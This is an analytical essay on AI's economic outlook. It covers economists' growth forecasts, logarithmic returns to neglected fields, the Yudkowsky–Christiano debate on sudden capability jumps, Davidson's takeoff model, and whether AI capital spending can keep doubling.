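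The raw answers show why the first part is so small. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist thinks rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so that 13-point difference in probability changes the growth forecast by about 0.13 points. When economists assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

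This also means news about capability barely affects a typical economist's forecast. Weighting the three scenarios' medians by their probabilities gives 2.5%. If Todd's findings persuaded an economist to rule out slow progress and move all of its 39% probability to the rapid scenario, the forecast would rise only to 3.0%.

The same calculation gives a very different result for someone who expects explosive growth from highly capable AI. If rapid progress meant growth of 30%, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% would raise expected growth by about 3.7 percentage points. That may explain why the economist Tom Cunningham concluded, contrary to Karger and colleagues, that people disagree mainly about the future of AI and not about economics. He compared economists with AI insiders, whereas the variance figures describe economists alone. Moll and Imas don't fit his account, though. They believe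 an explosion in capabilities is already happening but still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years.

The scenarios are also broad enough to hide some disagreement about capability. One economist may take "rapid" to mean excellent software and clumsy robots, and another may imagine both working well. Respondents also predicted which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match, which isn't quite the same as predicting AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected how it reported a question of this kind after readers pointed out the difference.

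Debate doesn't seem to resolve much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk Magazine, 2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 5% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave 25%. After both groups read each other's arguments, with rewards for understanding the other side, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the AI experts' didn't change. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the arguments and came no closer to agreeing.

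Forecasts of adoption should be easier to check. The median economist expected people to use generative AI in 10% of working hours in 2030, while LEAP's experts expected 18%. The share was about 3.4% in 2024 and 5.7% at the end of 2025, if Todd's figure for work tasks measures the same thing. If it keeps growing by the same amount each year, it will reach roughly 15% by the end of 2029, so the economists' forecast already looks low.

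But hours of use don't explain the differences in expected growth. These are the median forecasts for 2050 if AI progress is rapid:

| Group | Working hours that use generative AI | Yearly GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 62% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 33% | 4.0% |

Economists and AI experts expect almost the same amount of AI use, but their growth forecasts differ by 1.8 percentage points. Superforecasters expect about half as much use as economists but slightly more growth. The groups must therefore disagree about how much AI adds in each hour people use it, how much it does unattended, or what else holds the economy back.

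## What neglectedness implies for future capability growth and returns

Over the past 18 months, people who extrapolated AI's recent progress made better forecasts than people who expected it to slow. But spending on AI also grew very fast during that time. A field that has had little money can improve quickly while spending grows, then slow down when spending levels off. The neglectedness argument is about how much of AI's progress depends on this growth in spending.

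### Logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many separate problems. If R is everything the field has spent so far, and k and c are constants:

Results = k × ln R + c

The logarithm appears because problems differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest spend $10 million on the first ten, then $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each roughly tenfold rise in total spending solves ten more problems.

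An extra dollar adds about k ÷ R, so its value is inversely proportional to R, the total the field has already spent. If a field has spent $10 million, another $10 million adds 0.69k. If it has spent $10 billion, another $10 million adds 0.001k, about one seven-hundredth as much.

Neglected fields are also the ones that can advance suddenly. A company that puts $1 billion into a field that has only ever spent $1 million doubles the field's cumulative spending about ten times at once. Nobody can do that for a field that has spent $1 trillion, because ten more doublings would cost more than eight years of world output.

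The comparison between fields assumes that k is the same in both. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* objects that diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that a neglected field gains most from new money. People may have ignored the field because solving its problems would be worthless or nearly impossible. It may also need a large sum before it produces results, as astronomy would if the only useful telescope cost $1 billion.

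The formula is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites research that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but roughly square-root returns in new ones, though it measured progress crudely, by counting first-rate contributors. With square-root returns, an extra dollar achieves about 32 times as much in a field that has had a thousandth of the spending, compared with 1,000 times as much under logarithmic returns. The formula also fails when one discovery is far larger than the next biggest, because results then arrive in a single step. Yudkowsky expects something like this in AI.

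Under logarithmic returns, the speed of progress depends only on the percentage growth rate of spending. In Cotton-Barratt's medical example, if research spending rises by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% rise in spending adds about 0.6 months. The United States has approved roughly the same number of new drugs each year while spending has grown exponentially, which fits logarithmic returns but may have other causes.

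AI algorithms seem to do much better than that, since their efficiency grows by a large multiple every year. But the formula can allow for this if each discovery multiplies the gains from earlier ones. Two discoveries that each halve the cost of training a model together cut it to a quarter, so a steady flow of discoveries produces exponential gains in efficiency.

### From one programmer to a large laboratory

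Christiano used the same idea to explain when technology improves suddenly. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he said that things are easier to improve when people haven't spent much money on them (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Once a technology matters, many teams compete to improve it. They use up the easy gains, and their small advances add up to a fairly predictable trend.

Christiano's main example was the board game Go. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs improved by about one stone a year, a stone being roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur grades. The first published version of DeepMind's AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, barely above the trend. Its successor, AlphaZero, was far above the trend. Figures that Christiano and colleagues discussed put it about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo rating scale. Programs had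 been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. Christiano had at first thought AlphaZero was five or six years ahead of schedule. The Elo figures suggested 11 years, at least two of which he attributed to extra hardware, and his final guess was about ten.

He attributed the jump to the shift from individual programmers to a large laboratory. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the progress look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that a stone corresponded to a roughly fixed number of Elo points.

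Logarithmic returns make the size of the jump unsurprising. If total effort on Go had been growing by 30% a year, ten years of progress would take about 14 times as much effort, which one well-funded team could supply. At 10% a year, 2.6 times as much would be enough. But nobody recorded spending on Go, so one could explain almost any jump by assuming a large enough increase in spending.

Chess is a rough comparison. AlphaZero also played chess, which programmers had worked on much harder, and Yudkowsky couldn't recall anyone being surprised by a break in the chess trend. That fits Christiano's account, but Yudkowsky's explanation was that DeepMind wanted to play chess with simpler, more general code and had little interest in raw strength.

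### The Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were gliders with no engine, not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. A technology's predecessors can therefore have nearly all of its parts but none of its usefulness. Christiano answered that the Flyer had to improve a lot before it mattered, that flight became an industry along the way, and that so few people were working on it because it was useless at first.

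They are both right about aeroplanes, because powered flight was a threshold and carrying passengers profitably took years of further work. So the Wright Flyer supports Yudkowsky's view only if an AI prototype could skip those years. He thinks it could by improving itself, which aeroplanes can't do.

The atomic bomb is harder for Christiano to explain. In AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the gain in energy per kilogram equals about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The Manhattan Project cost $20–26 billion in 2014 dollars, and by one estimate 90% of that went on factories and fissile material. Measured by cost, though, there may have been no gain at all:

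| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine atomic bombs | $111,000 |
| A planned American arsenal, 2013 | $400 |

The figures for ordinary explosives exclude the cost of the rest of the bomb, so they make the older technology look cheaper than it was. The 2013 figure is very rough, but it suggests that most of the fall in cost came after nuclear weapons had become an industry, as Christiano would expect.

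Yudkowsky objected that somebody can always find a graph that makes a revolution look like a continuation of past trends, especially by dividing the destruction by the whole industry's costs. The objection is fair, because cost per ton doesn't show that one aircraft could now destroy a city. Christiano conceded that the bomb was further from the usual pattern than almost any other technology and called it "the outer limit of what looks plausible". He also noted that the country that built the bomb accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, so the bomb didn't come from a small, obscure project.

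Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy concerns the threshold at which a nuclear pile's chain reaction sustains itself, not the power of the finished weapon. A pile can cross that threshold whether or not the field is well funded, so heavy investment wouldn't rule out a similar threshold in AI.

Even a huge jump in capability may take time to change the world. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but commenters on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* note that it had fewer than 100 in 1948 and only slow bombers to carry them. They disagree about whether the monopoly was a decisive advantage. One argues that AI would spread faster because software is trivial to copy. Copying a model is easy, but running a million copies takes chips and electricity, which is where most AI spending now goes.

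### Is AI still neglected?

In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. He thought it would be hard, though possible, for anyone to pull far ahead of an industry investing hundreds of billions. TrendForce forecasts that nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion on capex in 2026. Most of that will buy equipment rather than research, but by Christiano's standard AI as a whole is no longer neglected.

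Parts of AI may still be neglected. Yudkowsky imagined someone putting $1 billion into a "weird outskirt" of AI where nobody had yet invested $100 million. That area would be neglected, as Go was in 2012, even though AI as a whole would look crowded. Christiano's theory gives no rule for where one field ends and another begins, so after a jump in capabilities its supporters could always say that the relevant field had been small. To test the theory fairly, they would have to name the neglected areas in advance.

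Christiano replied that big projects have already found the easy improvements, so an outsider rarely overtakes them with a single trick. This argument becomes more convincing as companies grow richer and search more widely. It is weakest for ideas that look useless until they work, because companies have little reason to fund them.

### When the money arrives late

Christiano accepted that if AI that improves AI resembled computer Go, the field might grow within a few years from "a few individuals" to Google spending $10 billion, and progress would be faster than its earlier trend. Yudkowsky thought this was possible but not essential to his own view. Christiano also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused for some time to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds.

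Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned a late rush of money into a model. Tom Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second kind would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, with anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The growth of effective compute depends on three things:

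Effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

In Davidson's model, investors and governments "wake up" to AI's value once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Developers then triple the share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run each year, until the share can't rise further. After that, spending on training can grow only as fast as total spending on chips, which he expected to double about every three years. Effective compute therefore grows roughly fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year later.

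At that pace, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years. When the model also lets AI speed up research and economic growth, his best-guess inputs give five years. Varying the inputs at random gives a median of three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than ten months and a one-in-ten chance of more than 12 years.

Neglect makes takeoff faster in this model. If advanced AI turns out to be easy to build, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when investors recognize AI's value, so developers can raise that share a lot in a short time. If AI is hard to build, they will have already made most of that increase before the final stage of its development.

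The model assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train such a system with 2020 methods, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. It also treats progress as continuous and ignores data shortages and deployment delays. Its results can't be evidence against Yudkowsky's threshold, because the model assumes there isn't one.

### How long can spending keep doubling?

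If investors have spent too little on a technology, growth can be very fast while they correct the mistake. Suppose they would spend $1 trillion a year on it if they understood it, but spend only $1 billion. Once they see its value, they double their spending every year for ten years, which closes the gap. Spending then grows with the economy, at perhaps 5% a year. If returns are logarithmic, the yearly progress from spending eventually drops by 93%.

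The drop is gradual when old research keeps its value. If yearly spending stays flat after a long run of doubling, total spending to date still grows by about 50% in the next year, 33% in the year after and 25% in the third. Someone who measured progress during the ten years of doubling would have found a reliable trend, but much of it would have come from a one-time change in investors' views.

AI spending is now large enough that the end of such a period is foreseeable. Telecompaper reports that TrendForce expects the nine companies' capex to grow by 106% in 2026. The next table shows what would happen if capex kept doubling every year, assuming that world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

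| Year | Capex | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.96tn | 0.8% |
| 2027 | $1.9tn | 1.5% |
| 2028 | $3.8tn | 2.9% |
| 2029 | $7.7tn | 5.5% |
| 2030 | $15tn | 10% |
| 2031 | $31tn | 20% |

The world now puts roughly a quarter of its output into all investment, from houses to factories. Capex at a tenth of output in 2030 would take up about two-fifths of that, and another year of doubling would leave little for anything else. Slower growth would delay this only slightly. TrendForce forecasts a 60% rise in 2027, and at that rate capex would reach a tenth of world output in 2032. The limit would rise only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, as it does in GATE.

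A shortage of electricity could stop the doubling sooner. Suppose a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $50 billion, including its chips. If companies spent all the money in the table on such data centres, they would add about 570 gigawatts of demand between 2027 and 2030, more than the average electricity use of the United States. They would also need power lines and permission to build them.

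Chip supply has a similar problem because factories take about two years to build. If demand doubles every year, chipmakers have to start building now for sales four times as large as today's. If demand instead stays at today's level, three quarters of that capacity will sit idle. A careful chipmaker will build less than its customers ask for, so part of the extra spending will raise prices instead of output. Carollo and colleagues found that this was already happening with memory chips. Capex can therefore keep doubling for a while after computing power stops doubling.

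### Spending, hardware and algorithms

If spending stopped growing, AI progress would slow but not stop. Suppose spending doubles each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 each year. The figure for algorithms matches an estimate that Carollo and colleagues cite, and the other two are illustrative.

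Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which shows how much each part contributes:

ln 8.4 = ln 2 + ln 1.4 + ln 3, or 2.13 = 0.69 + 0.34 + 1.10

Spending growth contributes 0.69 of the 2.13 annual logarithmic growth rate of effective compute. If spending stops growing, that rate falls by about a third, and effective compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. Algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold to make up the difference.

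The loss is larger if better algorithms depend on more computing power. Researchers find improvements by running experiments, often many small training runs, and they may need ever larger experiments to learn anything new. The table's estimates are based on the assumption that the part of algorithmic progress that depends on computing power slows in proportion to the slowdown in physical computing growth.

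| After spending stops growing | Yearly growth in algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Fall in logarithmic rate | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms don't depend on compute | 3.0 times | 4.2 times | 33% | 6.4 |
| Half of algorithmic progress depends on it | 2.1 times | 2.9 times | 50% | 8.6 |
| All of it depends on compute | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 67% | 13 |

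If all three factors kept growing at their full rates, a 10,000-fold rise would take 4.3 years, about half of Davidson's eight. Neither figure includes any help from AI. Davidson deliberately used a cautious assumption for algorithms, a doubling every 2.5 years, and expected spending on chips to grow much more slowly than it has. The comparison is loose because total capex can grow faster or slower than spending on the largest training run.

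AI's help with research could change the bottom row most. METR tentatively credits AI with much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If AI systems can find better algorithms by thinking harder about old experiments, progress may continue with little new hardware. If they mostly propose more experiments, they will increase the demand for chips, and a shortage will hold them back as it does human researchers.

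Falling costs also affect investors' returns. If spending stayed flat and this did not slow algorithmic progress, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $240 million next year and $57 million the year after. An early investor gets much more progress per dollar than a late one but has only a short time to profit before rivals can build the same thing cheaply. Spending on a neglected field can therefore be excellent for society but a poor investment for those who fund it, and some past under-investment in AI may have been sensible caution.

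### Revenue and the next round of investment

How quickly AI earns money helps determine how long investment in it can keep growing. An industry that funds all its spending from its own earnings can't keep increasing that spending faster than its rate of return. Suppose equipment lasts four years and earns the same amount, after running costs, at the end of each year, and its owners reinvest all those earnings.

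| Yearly earnings per dollar of equipment | Fastest lasting growth without outside money |
|---|---|
| $0.25 | 0% |
| $0.40 | 22% |
| $0.55 | 41% |
| $0.71 | 60% |
| $1.07 | 100% |

To double its spending every year using only what its equipment earns, the industry would have to earn back slightly more than the full price of that equipment within 12 months. Nothing suggests it is close to this. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft recently gained about 55 cents of yearly cloud revenue for each dollar of the previous year's capex, before running costs. Even if running costs were zero, that would support growth of only 41% a year. The money for faster growth has to come from lenders, shareholders or profits on older businesses such as advertising.

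Slow adoption widens the gap. If customers take an extra year to start using the equipment, earnings of 40 cents a year support growth of 15% instead of 22%, even though each machine earns the same total. Delays like those David found in factory electrification would therefore slow AI's technical progress as well as its economic effects, because less money would be available for the next generation of models.

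Fast revenue also makes outside money easier to raise, because lenders and shareholders can see customers paying. Christiano expected hopes of future profit to drive most of the late investment, whereas Yudkowsky thought investment would grow rapidly mainly if AI could make huge profits without regulators getting in the way. Capex growth so far has depended more on hopes of future profit than either of them might have expected, since the generative AI industry's total sales are only about a fifth of the nine companies' spending.

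Outside finance can stop for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rise in interest rates or the failure of a large borrower. Companies would then have to cut spending to what they earn, and slower improvement in their models could reduce the new uses that drive revenue. The same feedback also works in the other direction when a better model brings in new customers, as coding agents did for Anthropic.

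### Continued growth, a plateau and a crash

The next table continues the earlier example to 2030. Under continued growth, spending doubles every year. In the plateau it stays at its 2026 level. In the crash it falls by 70% in 2027 and then stays flat.

| Path | Effective compute in 2030 if algorithms don't depend on compute (2026 = 1) | If they depend on it entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 5,000 | 5,000 |
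| Plateau | 310 | 16 |
| Crash | 93 | 1.3 |

The crash leaves AI less than a year behind the plateau if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on computing power, but almost stops AI progress until the end of the decade if it depends on it entirely. This dependence therefore matters more than the exact size of the fall in spending for estimating how much a financial crash would slow AI. The table overstates the damage in one respect, because it counts only each year's new spending. Chips that companies already own would keep working after a crash, and bankrupt owners might sell them cheaply to researchers.

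Under **continued growth**, investors do well only if revenue grows at least as fast as spending for most of the period. Otherwise, the amount they could lose keeps growing even though each year's results look acceptable. Companies also run into the limits on electricity and chips, and each dollar buys less computing power as they bid against one another.

A plateau in AI capabilities could be surprisingly good for investors. AI companies could keep more of what they earn, because they would need to replace old equipment but not add more. Their revenue could still rise for years as customers learned to use the models and reorganised around them. Chipmakers and data-centre builders would suffer most, since they depend on those companies expanding. The main danger for AI developers would be cheaper rivals catching up once the best models stopped improving so fast.

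In a crash, lenders and recent shareholders would lose the most, while users would keep existing models and might pay less to run them. Sellers of computing power would also lose some customers, because AI companies buy it with their investors' money. AI's economic value could still grow afterwards, as internet use did after 2000, but a new generation of models might have to wait until the industry could pay for it from sales.

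These paths could look alike for the first few months of a slowdown, since a late shipment also lowers capex. Several signs together would help tell them apart.

| Evidence | Continued growth | Plateau | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | Rise in computing power as well as in dollars | Settle near what companies need for replacement | Fall below replacement, with cancellations |
| Rent for older chips | Stays high | Falls about as fast as new chips improve | Falls much faster, and many chips stand idle |
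| Money for new equipment | AI customers pay a growing share | AI customers pay for most replacements | Lenders withdraw and owners sell equipment to repay them |
| Revenue from firms outside the AI industry | Grows at least as fast as capex | Grows while capex doesn't | Holds up better than sales to AI start-ups |

Researchers could estimate how far algorithms depend on computing power, which none of these signs would reveal, by comparing AI laboratories whose chip supplies have grown at different rates. They would check how much efficiency each laboratory gained on a fixed test. They would have to allow for copying, since a laboratory with few chips can use discoveries that a richer one paid for.

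If chip orders crashed, scores on capability tests would be among the last things to change. New models could still set records at first, because companies can take months to release a model after training it and would already have bought the chips for the next one.
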